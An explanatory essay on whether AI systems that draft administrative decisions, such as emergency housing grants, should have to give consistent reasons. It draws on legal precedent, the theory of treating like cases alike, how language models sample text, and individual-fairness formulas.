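# Should AI systems have to give consistent reasons in similar cases? The legal rule of treating like cases alike, applied to AI

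## What does it mean to require consistent reasons from an AI?

Someone who is required to give consistent reasons must give a reason the same weight in every case where it comes up, or explain why its weight has changed. Judges in common law countries such as England and the United States work under a version of this rule. When a case is like an earlier one, the judge must follow the earlier decision or point to a difference between the two. Courts also expect government agencies to explain why they treat similar people differently. Public bodies and private arbitration services have begun to use AI systems that draft decisions and the reasons for them, and it is an open question whether those reasons should have to meet the same rule.

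### Two applicants for an emergency grant

Suppose a housing authority uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide applications for emergency grants and write letters explaining each decision. The authority's guidance lists the four features of an application that matter, which researchers who model legal reasoning call factors. An eviction notice (f1) and a dependent child (f2) favour a grant, while savings (a1) and a previous refusal of an offer of housing (a2) count against one. The guidance leaves the balance between these factors to judgement, as guidance for human officers often does.

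Ana and Ben apply in the same week. Each has an eviction notice, one child and £4,000 in savings, and neither has ever turned down an offer of housing. Their names, streets and the order of the papers in their files differ, but none of that should affect the decision, so theirs are like cases.

| Applicant | For | Against | Decision | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | f1, f2 | a1 | Grant | A child's need for a home outweighs the savings. |
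| Ben | f1, f2 | a1 | Grant | The eviction notice outweighs the savings. A dependent child alone would not. |

Ana and Ben both received grants, and an officer who read either letter by itself would probably sign it. But suppose Carla then applies, with a child and £4,000 in savings but no eviction notice. She would get a grant under the reason the model gave Ana, but not under the one it gave Ben. An adviser with both letters could not tell Carla whether she qualifies, and the authority could cite one of them to support whichever decision the model made.

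### Repeat, outcome and reason consistency

An AI system's rationale is the set of reasons it states for a decision, whether in a letter like Ana's or in working it writes out beforehand. "Consistency" can refer to the decision, the rationale, or the system's behaviour when someone runs it twice. People who promise consistent AI seldom say which they mean.

Repeat consistency means that the same system gives the same answer when someone runs the identical case again. The model lacks repeat consistency if the authority resubmits Ana's file unchanged and the model now refuses her. Outcome consistency means that like cases receive the same decision. The model meets this standard for Ana and Ben, since both got grants. Reason consistency means that a reason relied on in one case has the same force in every like case, or that the decision-maker explains the difference. The model fails this standard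 because a child outweighs savings in one letter but not in the other.

A system can have any of these properties and lack another. If the model returned the same letter for Ana's file a thousand times but refused Ben because his file opens with a bank statement, it would have perfect repeat consistency but poor outcome consistency. The letters in the table show outcome consistency without reason consistency. The reverse is also possible. Suppose the authority concludes in March that it has been giving savings too little weight. The model then refuses an applicant exactly like Ana, with a letter that states the change and the authority's grounds for it. In an explained departure like this one, the outcomes differ but the explanation keeps the reasons consistent.

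Outcome consistency without repeat consistency is usually luck. If the model approves applications like Ana's in nine runs out of ten, and five such applicants get one run each, all five will receive grants about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). An auditor who looked only at the letters sent out would therefore find no inconsistency more often than not.

Being consistent in all these senses does not make a decision right. A model that gave children no weight in any case or letter would be consistent, but it would still fail to follow the authority's guidance.

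### Precedent, and what courts ask of agencies

A precedent is an earlier decision that counts in deciding a later case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts this with the way individuals think. A person who has changed their mind normally has no obligation to follow their earlier decision, whereas institutions often treat their earlier decisions as a constraint, whether or not they still believe those decisions were correct. A language model is in neither position by default, because it handles each file in a separate run. Ana's letter has no bearing on Ben's unless someone includes it in the model's input.

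The binding part of a precedent is the reason that decided the case, which lawyers call the ratio decidendi. Later courts may disregard other remarks in the judgment, which are called obiter dicta, or things said in passing. The grant to Ben did not depend on the remark about children in his letter, so a court would treat that remark as obiter and start from Ana's ruling when deciding Carla's case. Someone checking the model would have less reason to ignore the remark, because it is evidence that the model weighs the same factor in two different ways.

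Judges rarely label their own ratio, so later courts have to work out what it is and how general it is. In the encyclopedia's example, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and won a case against the manufacturer. The ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if carelessly made. Ana's letter has the same problem on a smaller scale. An applicant who looks after an elderly parent would want to know whether the reason concerned only children or dependants of any age.

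A later court that does not want to follow a binding precedent can distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. Dev has an eviction notice, a child and the same savings as Ana, but he turned down a flat that the authority offered last year. The model refuses him a grant and writes that a child outweighs savings but does not outweigh savings and a refused offer together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal conditions for distinguishing a precedent: the new ruling must keep the factors in the old one, and it must still support the old result. Dev's letter meets both, because Ana, who never refused an offer, would still get her grant under it. Formal models of precedent differ on how much room these conditions leave for distinguishing.

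Many earlier decisions are not binding. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), heard by the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), the UK tax authority relied on a ruling from what it called parallel proceedings, where another tribunal had reportedly refused similar requests for documents. Judge Christopher McNall said that the ruling was not binding and that he could not assess its persuasive weight from the material supplied. He then ordered part of the disclosure. A housing authority is closer to this position, because it is an agency and its own earlier letters do not bind it as precedent.

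Courts control agencies in another way, through judicial review. A reviewing court generally asks whether the agency kept within its legal powers and whether its reasons can support the result, rather than deciding the case afresh. In some circumstances it will treat an unexplained break with past practice as arbitrary. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a Nevada district court may not substitute its own judgment for that of the official who heard an unemployment appeal. When a court has less power to reopen the merits, more depends on the reasons in front of it. Canada's immigration department sends refused applicants the officer's decision note, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, and the Federal Court can request the complete reasons. The software behind a refusal gets less attention. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the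 limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that applicants who object to Chinook, a tool that officers use to process applications, must show how it affected the decision in their case.

### How a language model produces a decision and a reason

A language model writes text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on all the text so far, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is the main reason the same file can produce different letters. Suppose that at the point where Ana's letter states the decision, "granted" has a probability of 90% and "refused" 10%. Two runs of that file will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

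Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between the two probabilities, from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance of a refusal drops to about 1.2%. At zero, the software always takes the most likely piece, although tiny numerical differences between runs on busy servers can still change the result when two pieces are almost equally likely. A low temperature makes repeated runs on the same file more consistent, but it does much less for Ben, whose file contains different words and so produces different probabilities from the start. A real letter involves hundreds of these choices, and each affects the ones that follow, so a letter that happens to open with the child is likely to continue with reasons about the child.

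Many current models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In Dev's case, this text might list the four factors, compare them and arrive at a refusal, and the model would then write the letter. The chain of thought can influence the decision because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones, but it may leave out other things that influenced the decision.

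Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the decision. Ben's letter cites the eviction notice. The notice may have been decisive, or the model may have reacted to something else in the file, such as the name of his street, and then written the kind of sentence such letters usually contain. The law professor Eric Posner raised this doubt in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he accepted that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments but thought it unclear whether those arguments determine their decisions.

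In an experiment, the Rotterdam district court deliberately separated deciding from explaining. Judges decided a criminal sentence themselves and used AI only to help structure and word the written grounds for it, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie. A model in that role could produce well-ordered grounds that are very similar from case to case without having any part in the decisions they justify. The Rotterdam judges knew their own reasons and could correct the draft against them, but nobody at the housing authority can do that for Ben's letter.

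### Where AI already drafts reasoned decisions

The grant scheme is invented, but parts of it exist. *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), from England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), describes the nearest match, a three-month trial developed with nine councils. The tool on trial drafts housing plans for homeless people from a recorded conversation and helps officers find similar cases. It does not decide who gets help, and officers approve everything it drafts. MHCLG evaluated the tool for accuracy, accessibility and bias between groups. A check for group bias would probably miss the conflict between Ana's letter and Ben's, which has nothing to do with what group either belongs to.

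The use of AI has gone further in planning permission. Google DeepMind and the UK government are building a tool for applications such as loft conversions and extensions. According to Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, it drafts the officer's report, including the rationale. It also logs its work at each step, which they call a chain of thought in a looser sense of the term. The planning officer can edit the reasoning and makes the decision. Three councils began testing the prototype in May 2026. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises residents "faster, more consistent decisions" and includes precedent among the things the tool will point out to officers, but does not specify whether the reasons will be consistent too.

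Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (2025) has offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, if both sides opt in. It drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained it on past construction awards, so earlier decisions influence its drafts, but only in the diffuse way that training data influences any model.

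The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has made the strongest claims about consistency. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the agency's tool, which compares the transcript of an appeal hearing with relevant cases and law and recommends a decision to a referee. In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency rated case consistency "significantly improved" but gave no figure. In March 2026 it was still testing the tool on old appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool had at times cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, though the agency's director said these faults were fixed. The contract with Google requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of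 ten. A tool could meet that accuracy requirement and still make its errors at random, so that people in the same position got different recommendations.

Some bodies have chosen not to use AI in this way. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada, which hears benefit appeals, has a policy that its members do not use AI to analyse evidence or make decisions (*The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI*).

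### Who would do the checking

An overseer is anyone with authority to check an AI system's decisions: a court, a regulator, an auditor, the organisation that deploys the system or the company that developed it. Overseers do not all have access to the same evidence. A court reviewing the decision to refuse Carla would have her letter and any others her lawyer had found. The housing authority has every letter and could search them for conflicts. Testing repeat consistency requires access to the model, which the authority and the developer have but a court ordinarily does not.

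In the English, Nevadan and arbitration schemes, a person approves each draft as a safeguard. That person can catch a mistake that is visible within a single file, but may miss even that. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that Canada's immigration department refused a biomedical researcher in a letter describing job duties she had never performed. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified the content. A conflict between two files is harder to notice, because each letter can be reasonable on its own and the officer who signs Ben's may never have seen Ana's.

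Whether overseers should require consistent reasons therefore depends partly on whether they can find the inconsistencies, and even more on whether the stated reasons are faithful to how the model makes decisions. If the reasons in the letters have some influence on the model's decisions, Carla can use Ana's letter to predict her own result and to contest it. Otherwise, the requirement might make the authority's letters more consistent without changing Carla's chances.

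## What makes two cases relevantly alike?

Ana's and Ben's applications are alike only because the housing authority's guidance specifies which factors matter. Without it, someone could call the cases different because the applicants live on different streets. A rule of treating like cases alike therefore needs a separate standard for deciding which cases are alike. Legal theorists have long argued about whether the rule adds anything once that standard is in place.

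### The charge that the maxim is empty

"Treat like cases alike" goes back to Aristotle's discussion of justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The law professor Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* (2018), considers the maxim almost completely empty. He cites a long line of earlier critics, among them H. L. A. Hart, Kenneth Winston (1974) and Peter Westen, who called his 1982 article *The Empty Idea of Equality*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

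1. Any two cases share some features and differ in others.
2. "Like" cannot mean alike in every feature, because then no two cases would be like. Nor can it mean alike in at least one, because then all of them would be.
3. It must mean alike in the features that matter to the decision.
4. Only some further standard, such as a statute or a policy, can pick out those features and settle what follows from them.
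5. Anyone who applies that standard correctly to each case has already treated like cases alike, so the maxim has no work left to do.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion follows only if the standard settles every case. If the guidance entitled everyone with an eviction notice to a grant, an officer could decide Ana's and Ben's cases without comparing them. But the guidance leaves officers to judge how to balance the factors, so an officer could properly have granted or refused Ana's application. Once the authority has granted it, the guidance alone cannot explain what would be wrong with refusing Ben, but the maxim can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that equality has real force where the law left more than one outcome open. Whether Ana's grant should carry any weight in Ben's case still needs a separate argument.

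The maxim is useful even where the standard is complete. If two applicants match on every relevant factor and receive opposite decisions, at least one decision is wrong, and an overseer can know this without knowing which. The same applies to reasons, since Ana's letter and Ben's cannot both be right about how a child compares with savings. Once someone has decided which factors are relevant, an overseer can therefore find errors without first working out the correct answer to each case, which helps a lot when correct answers are disputed or hard to work out.

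In *Matadeen and others v M G C Pointu and others (Mauritius)*, a 1998 appeal to the Privy Council in London, Lord Hoffmann called treating like cases alike "a general axiom of rational behaviour". Lawyers have quoted the phrase ever since. Robert Walker, in *Treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently*, a speech on discrimination law, compares those who do so to people who cite a line of satirical verse as serious moral authority. He points out that Hoffmann immediately doubted whether so banal a principle could decide the appeal and asked what counts as a valid reason for treating people differently.

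### Purposes, reasons and categories

One reply to Hoffmann's question is that the rule's purpose determines which cases are alike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. If the grant scheme counts savings because people with money can pay for somewhere to stay, then £4,000 in a current account is unlike £4,000 in a pension the applicant cannot touch for twenty years.

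Comparing cases by a rule's purpose works well when the rule has one well-known purpose, but it is harder with surrogacy. Harvard's *The Significance of Reasoning By Analogy & Precedent in Legal Argument* describes law students asking whether a paid surrogacy agreement is more like selling a baby, which is illegal, or more like an employment contract, which is lawful. The law has good reasons both to prevent the sale of children and to let people earn money by their work. The two sides disagree about which purpose should prevail, and the comparison can't settle anything until someone decides that.

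Another reply is to look at the reasons behind the earlier decision. The applicant who looks after an elderly parent wants to rely on Ana's letter. Their cases are different if the authority favours families with children because losing a home disrupts schooling, but alike if it does so because a dependant cannot find shelter alone. Ana's letter mentions only "a child's need for a home", which fits either explanation. Fuller reasons would make it easier to tell which later cases are like hers, and so to check the model's consistency.

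A decision-maker can also keep a list of recognised categories and ask whether a new case fits one of them. This makes decisions easier to predict, but the categories may have little in common. English criminal law has tried all these approaches to decide when consent makes it lawful to injure someone.

### Brown, Wilson and the initials

In *R v Brown* (1994), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, considered the case of men who had injured one another during consensual sado-masochistic sex. The majority held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm (an injury that is more than trifling) unless there is a good reason for the injury, and that sexual gratification is not a good reason. Surgery, boxing, tattooing, ear-piercing and ritual circumcision remained lawful.

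Two years later, in *R v Wilson* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had branded his initials on his wife with a hot knife. She had wanted a tattoo of his name, but he did not know how to tattoo. The judges saw no "logical difference" between the branding and a tattoo. They added that what a husband and wife agree to do in private at home is not normally a matter for the criminal law.

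Wilson's case could therefore be distinguished from Brown's either because the branding resembled a tattoo or because the couple were married. A later defendant might be able to rely on only one of these reasons. Lord Burnett (2018) mentioned only the marriage when he summarised *Wilson* for the Court of Appeal in *BM, R v*. In *Martin Hobday v R*, Lord Justice Edis (2025) dealt with a man who had just met a 17-year-old and, at her request, cut his initial into her skin. The trial judge had treated the marriage as central to *Wilson* and refused to apply that decision. Hobday's lawyers replied that the likeness to tattooing had been the real reason for it.

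The Court of Appeal read *Wilson* much as Hobday's lawyers did, treating it as a case about tattooing and rejecting any rule that marriage can make criminal conduct lawful. It still dismissed his appeal. *Brown* had made branding, among other acts, unlawful, so *Wilson* was already "hard to justify", and Edis would not extend it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia, by contrast, gives tattooing and decorative branding as its example of a close analogy. The disagreement is over whether the similarity in purpose matters more than the difference in method, not over what either practice involves.

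The judges in *BM* had already fallen back on categories. A tattooist had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third customer's tongue, all with consent. He argued that this was a natural extension of tattooing and piercing, but the court agreed with the prosecution that it was cosmetic surgery. The exception for surgery did not protect him because he was not a surgeon. Burnett conceded that the exceptions were "at best ad hoc", but suggested that most of them may bring some social benefit or cover conduct that it would seem unreasonable to make a crime. The second feature comes close to restating the conclusion. He would allow new exceptions only, if at all, by close analogy with an existing one, and left anything bolder to Parliament because a criminal trial is a poor place to investigate social policy. The categories limit what judges can decide, but they do not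 explain why boxing is lawful and branding is not.

### What analogy can and cannot do

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) is the classic account of this kind of argument. Levi describes a judge who sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule implicit in the first and applies it to the second. The judge sees the similarity before stating the rule, so the rule can change as judges use it. Pima Open's *Module 5*, a chapter of an open textbook, sets out a four-step version by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: case A has characteristic X; case B differs from A in some ways but also has X; the law treats A in a certain way; so it should treat B the same way.

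In *Wilson*, arguments for either side can follow the four steps correctly. The branding is lawful if A is a tattoo and X is "a decorative mark that the wearer asked for", but it is a crime if A is one of the brandings in *Brown* and X is "a deliberate burn". Sunstein adds that the shared characteristic has to be relevant, but the four steps include no test of relevance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two theories of where that test comes from. In the first, a judge finds the principle that best explains and justifies the decided cases, then asks whether it covers the new one. Critics object that such a principle has to accommodate mistaken decisions, and they observe that judges talk more about how close two cases are than about a principle they share. In the second theory, which the encyclopedia favours, the judge asks how far the considerations that justified the earlier decision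 apply to the new facts. Other scholars think judges should follow rules and do without analogy. Rigoni (2014) replies in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy* that their criticisms of analogy count at least as much against rules, and that rule-based theories ignore the practice of distinguishing.

The American scholars known as legal realists thought judges usually chose the result first and then found a precedent to fit it. Overcoming Bias' *Flexible Legal Similarity* reports some evidence of this from two experiments published in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Undergraduates and law students read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute, which cited an earlier case as precedent. They were more likely to find the earlier case analogous when its outcome supported their own policy views. The participants were not judges, whose training may reduce this bias.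 Still, an overseer would be wise to write down the relevant factors before looking at the decisions.

Schauer agrees that people ascribe likeness rather than discover it, but he does not think this discredits precedent. In his view, the point of precedent is often to make decision-makers treat *unlike* cases alike. A pass/fail course does this when it gives the best student the same grade as one who barely passed. Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception, but he later accepted that decision as a precedent in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*, even though abortion and contraception differ in ways that plainly matter. Schauer thinks the gain in stability and predictability can justify setting such differences aside.

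The authority's list of factors has the same effect. Suppose Ella has an eviction notice, a child and £400 in savings. The guidance says "savings" without giving an amount, so under it her case is like that of Ana, who has £4,000. Ella could fairly object that her £400 should count for less. The authority could meet the objection by dividing savings into bands. It might then distinguish toddlers from teenagers, and eviction next week from eviction next month. Each refinement makes the comparison more accurate but leaves fewer applicants to compare. With enough detail, nobody has a like case, so the model could never fail a test of consistency. But if the list is too coarse, the model can pass only by ignoring differences that ought to matter.

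### When the maxim demands too much

Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike*, formalize the maxim and show that two well-known principles follow directly from it, so the maxim is not empty. The principles are Aristotle's proportionality, on which people's shares should be in proportion to what they merit, and Ronald Dworkin's integrity, on which the law should form a coherent set of principles. But they also find that the maxim decides far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most philosophers and lawyers would reject. In an earlier, harsher draft, *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike*, Johnson (2018) called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" in theory, though possibly useful in practice for the sake of other values.

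A housing example, separate from their proof, shows how a reasonable-sounding version of the maxim can demand too much. Suppose applicants count as alike if their savings are within £10 of each other and they match in every other way. If Ana has £4,000 and gets a grant, someone with £4,010 must get one too, and so must someone with £4,020. After 9,600 such steps, the authority owes a grant to an applicant with £100,000. It can avoid this only by setting a cutoff, and then two people £10 apart will get opposite decisions.

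Exact matching on a list of factors avoids the problem of small differences adding up, because it draws the lines between cases in advance. If the authority puts everyone with less than £5,000 in one band, applicants with £4,995 and £5,005 are unlike by definition, even if that seems odd to them.

### The machine-learning version

Computer scientists have tried to keep the idea of near-likeness and do without sharp lines. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard now known as individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). The gap between two people's treatment may not exceed the distance between the people:

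D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities of each decision the system could make about x. D measures the gap between two such sets. For a decision to grant or refuse, D can be the difference between the two applicants' chances of a grant. The other distance, d, measures how different the people are for the purposes of the task.

Suppose that every £10,000 of savings adds 1 to the distance between otherwise identical applicants. An extra £10 then adds 0.001, so it can lower someone's chance of a grant by at most 0.1 percentage points. Chances can fall gradually from 100% to zero over a range of £10,000, with no sharp cutoff, but everyone within that range then faces a lottery. Two identical applicants who each have a 50% chance satisfy the formula, yet they will receive different decisions half the time. Individual fairness therefore does not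 guarantee outcome consistency or repeat consistency, and it places no condition on the reasons in the letters.

The formula also doesn't specify how to measure d. Carla differs from Ana only in having no eviction notice, and Dev differs from her only in having refused an offer of housing. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of a grant, and the distance between two applicants is the total weight of the factors on which they differ. The table compares two sets of weights. One gives each of the four factors 0.25, and the other gives the eviction notice 0.7 and the other three factors 0.1 each.

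| Applicant compared with Ana | Distance, equal weights | Lowest chance allowed | Distance, eviction-heavy weights | Lowest chance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.25 | 65% | 0.7 | 20% |
| Dev | 0.25 | 65% | 0.1 | 80% |

With equal weights, the model has to give Carla at least a 65% chance, but with the other weights it could cut her chance to 20% and still count as fair. The guidance does not favour either set. If someone gave weight to street names, the model could even treat Ana and Ben differently without breaking the rule. The philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts makes the similar complaint that a family of similarity measures reveals only what users put in. It mentions the biologists of the 1960s and 1970s who hoped that computers could classify organisms without any theory of which traits mattered.

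Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this. They wanted the distance to be specific to the task, public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it. Later critics doubted that this was enough. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that recorded data may distort the qualities a decision is supposed to depend on, so two people who are actually similar can look far apart in the data. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher objected that a model can treat similar people equally badly. A model that refused everybody would satisfy the formula under any distance. Fleisher added that a distance learned from human judgements can absorb human bias, and that some values may be impossible to place on a single scale. He concluded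 that the formula cannot define fairness, because choosing the distance already requires moral judgements about fairness.

### Who lists the factors, and on what authority

An overseer cannot leave the choice of factors to the data, because the law forbids officials to use some features even when they predict accurately. Walker's speech describes British immigration officers at Prague Airport who questioned Roma travellers more closely than others. The officers' generalisation may well have been true, since Roma travellers were more likely to be planning to claim asylum, but the House of Lords unanimously found the practice discriminatory. A language model that has learned from past files could pick up such patterns from surnames or addresses, and high accuracy would not justify using them.

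Legislation rules out some features but seldom lists all those that count, and courts are reluctant to complete the list. Hoffmann observed in *Matadeen* that the reasons for treating people differently often involve social policy. Lord Carnwath relied on Hoffmann in a 2018 Supreme Court case in saying that judges should not always have the last word on whether a public body has treated people equally (UK Human Rights Blog, 2018). For a scheme like the emergency grants, completing the list therefore falls to the housing authority, which has the legal power to set the policy and has to answer for it. The model's developer and an auditor have no such power, though either could point out where the list is vague.

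The authority's list should still have to pass a test, and Paul Gowder proposes one in *The Rule of Law and Equality*, under which a distinction is irrelevant if officials cannot justify it to everyone concerned, using reasons they could all accept as public ones. The authority could probably justify to Dev why a refused offer of housing counts against him, but it would struggle to justify counting his street.

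Even a good list will leave out some relevant factors. Suppose the model gives Farid a grant although he matches a refused applicant on all four factors, and explains in its letter that he is recovering from major surgery. The guidance does not mention health, but a judge could distinguish an earlier case on a new ground like this, and an officer might want to do the same. If the authority lets its officers consider unlisted factors, Farid's recovery is a valid reason for the difference, and it should also count in favour of the next applicant recovering from surgery. If the list is closed, the grant is a mistake, however humane the reason. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the authority allows unlisted factors before checking the letters.

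## Why should an earlier decision count in a later like case?

Once the housing authority has settled its list of factors, an officer can see that Ben's case is like Ana's, but that does not yet give the officer a reason to make Ben a grant. The guidance leaves room for a refusal, and the officer may sincerely believe that Ana's grant was a mistake. Two law professors pose the maxim as a question in their titles, Strauss (2002) in *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* and Marmor (2004) in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*. Marmor answers that like cases should sometimes be treated alike, but less often than lawyers suppose.

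### When the reasons leave the result open

Marmor considers the maxim "treat like cases alike" only where it adds something to the other reasons for a decision, which is where those reasons leave more than one result open. This can happen because the choice within some range is arbitrary, as with the exact length of a prison sentence. It can also happen because two values, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, cannot be ranked against each other, or because a concept is vague. For example, "dishonest" may or may not describe a teacher who encourages a struggling pupil by slightly exaggerating his achievements.

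Marmor's main example is an armed robber for whom any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate. An earlier court gave a robber in the same position 10 years, and the new court is considering 12. Since 12 years is proportionate to the crime, the robber can complain only that the other man got two years less. The legal scholar Dan Markel would have taken his side. According to Hessick (2026), who sets out Markel's view in order to criticise it, Markel held that punishment is arbitrary unless it is uniform across people.

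Marmor finds two grounds for giving the robber 10 years and thinks both are limited. One is that people should be able to see that courts treat them equally. A robber who gets 12 years after someone else got 10 may reasonably suspect the judge of prejudice. A rule of uniformity would remove that suspicion and publicly affirm that the two men are equal before the law. But in Marmor's view, other concerns usually outweigh appearances. Uniformity takes away discretion that judges have for good reason, while published reasons and a right of appeal might reassure people just as well. The rule also would not stop a prejudiced judge, who could almost always find some difference between the cases. Marmor allows that appearances matter more where a particular prejudice, such as racism, is a serious danger.

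Published reasons are a weaker substitute at the housing authority, since they should reassure Ben only if they are faithful.

Marmor's other ground is that people rely on past decisions. This is somewhat circular, because people can reasonably expect courts to follow their earlier decisions only if courts usually do. A legal system might still choose to encourage the expectation because predictable law is useful. Marmor thinks it is useful for taxes, since people need to work out what their business will cost them, but not for punishments, since there is no reason to help criminals plan around their likely sentences. Emergency grants are closer to taxes, because Carla has to decide whether to wait for a grant or borrow money for a deposit now, and she can decide better if she knows how the authority treats people like her.

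Predictability also has drawbacks. Courts that are free to decide like cases differently can try more than one answer, learn from the results, and respond to communities with different preferences. Marmor adds that such experiments are pointless unless someone monitors their effects. If a model grants one application and refuses a matching one because of a random choice of words, the difference is not an experiment in his sense, because nobody planned it or is monitoring what happens to the two families.

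His argument applies better to the decisions than to the letters. He says coherence requires people to apply their reasons consistently, but not to reach the same result where those reasons do not settle it. An officer could honestly have told Ana that the guidance permitted either result and that the authority had chosen to help her. Instead, the reason given in her letter was that a child's need for a home outweighs the savings. If that reason settled her case, it should also settle Ben's.

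### Two wrongly convicted men

Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, describes a real dispute over compensation that raised the same problem as the armed robber. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey received life sentences for the 1978 murder of Carl Bridgewater, a thirteen-year-old boy killed during a burglary at a farm in the English West Midlands. They were still in prison eighteen years later, when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. Both men had a right to compensation, and the law required the independent assessor to take their other convictions into account. Sir David Calcutt took 10% off Robinson's award because of his long criminal record. Lord Brennan, who assessed Hickey's claim, took off 25%, although Hickey's record was if anything less bad.

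Hickey's challenge became part of *O'Brien v Independent Assessor*. The trial judge accepted that a single assessor would not have made such different deductions in the two cases, but he ruled against Hickey because Brennan's deduction, taken by itself, was not irrational. Hickey lost again in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords. Lord Bingham said that Brennan was not bound, or even entitled, to follow an earlier decision he considered wrong. English courts have generally taken the same approach to officials.

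Perry thinks that Brennan should have deducted 10%. To show why, he considers three versions of the principle that fairness requires like treatment.

Under the strong principle, the way an official treated the first case determines how to treat the second. If Calcutt had deducted too little by mistake, Brennan would have had to repeat the mistake. *Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023), a longer defence of the same argument, gives the starker example that executing one innocent person does not make it fair to execute another.

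The moderate principle treats the earlier decision as a reason that stronger reasons can outweigh. Perry rejects this too, because Robinson's imprisonment was not even a slight reason to imprison Hickey, who was just as innocent. And when the arguments are almost evenly balanced, a slight reason would be enough to lead an official to repeat an error.

The strong principle could be limited to mistakes in a person's favour, to prevent it from spreading harm. Perry objects that most civil cases have two sides, so a mistake in favour of one is a mistake against the other. This objection has less force for grants, since nobody was opposing Ana's application. But even with this limit, the principle would require the funder to follow one mistaken grant by paying every similar applicant until the money ran out.

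Under the weak principle, which Perry accepts, fairness gives a reason to decide a later case the same way as an earlier one only if the earlier decision was correct. Suppose two people make identical visa applications and an immigration officer ought to refuse both, but refuses one and grants the other. The person who was refused got the correct decision but can still object that someone in the same position got a more favorable one.

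### Why follow a decision that looks wrong?

Perry argues that the weak principle may still help Hickey, because Brennan may have been mistaken in thinking 10% was too low. The principle gives no reason to copy an incorrect decision, but if Brennan follows Calcutt and Calcutt was right, Hickey's award is both correct and fair. If Brennan departs from Calcutt's decision and is right, the award is correct but gains nothing in fairness, because there was no correct earlier award for it to match.

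Perry compares fairness to a bonus in a choice between two closed boxes, one of which contains $100. Anyone who finds the money in the right-hand box also gets a $50 bonus. If nothing else indicates where the money is, the right-hand box is the better choice, because it is worth $75 on average and the other is worth $50. Someone who could look inside would ignore the bonus and take the box with the money. Similarly, fairness makes a difference only because officials cannot be sure who is right.

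Perry therefore argues that an official should follow another official's earlier decision in a like case, unless the later official is more likely to decide correctly. Feeling sure is not enough, since the earlier official probably felt sure too.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Let a correct decision be worth 1 and an incorrect one nothing, and let fairness add 0.2 when a correct decision matches an earlier correct one. The two officials disagree, and exactly one of them is right. If the later official has a chance p of being the one who is right, then:

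value of departing = p × 1

value of following = (1 − p) × 1.2

Following is better as long as p is below 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

| Later official's chance of being right | Value of departing | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

On these numbers, an official who is slightly more likely to be right than the earlier one should still follow the earlier decision, which goes further than the rule. Perry accepts this possibility. In his example, the later court has a 60% chance of being right, and following the earlier decision is still better if fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness. He finds that weighting plausible but admits that he has no proper argument for it. The rule requires a weaker assumption, because when the officials are equally likely to be right, giving fairness any value at all is enough reason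 to follow the earlier decision.

Perry uses the same point to answer people who doubt the weak principle. Even someone who gives it one chance in a thousand of being true should follow precedent in a tie, since they lose nothing by doing so. But this argument works only for an exact tie. If fairness is worth 0.2 and has one chance in a thousand of mattering, the threshold drops from about 55% to 50.005%, so even a tiny advantage in skill or information would justify departing from precedent. Sceptics can therefore accept the argument without changing much of what they do.

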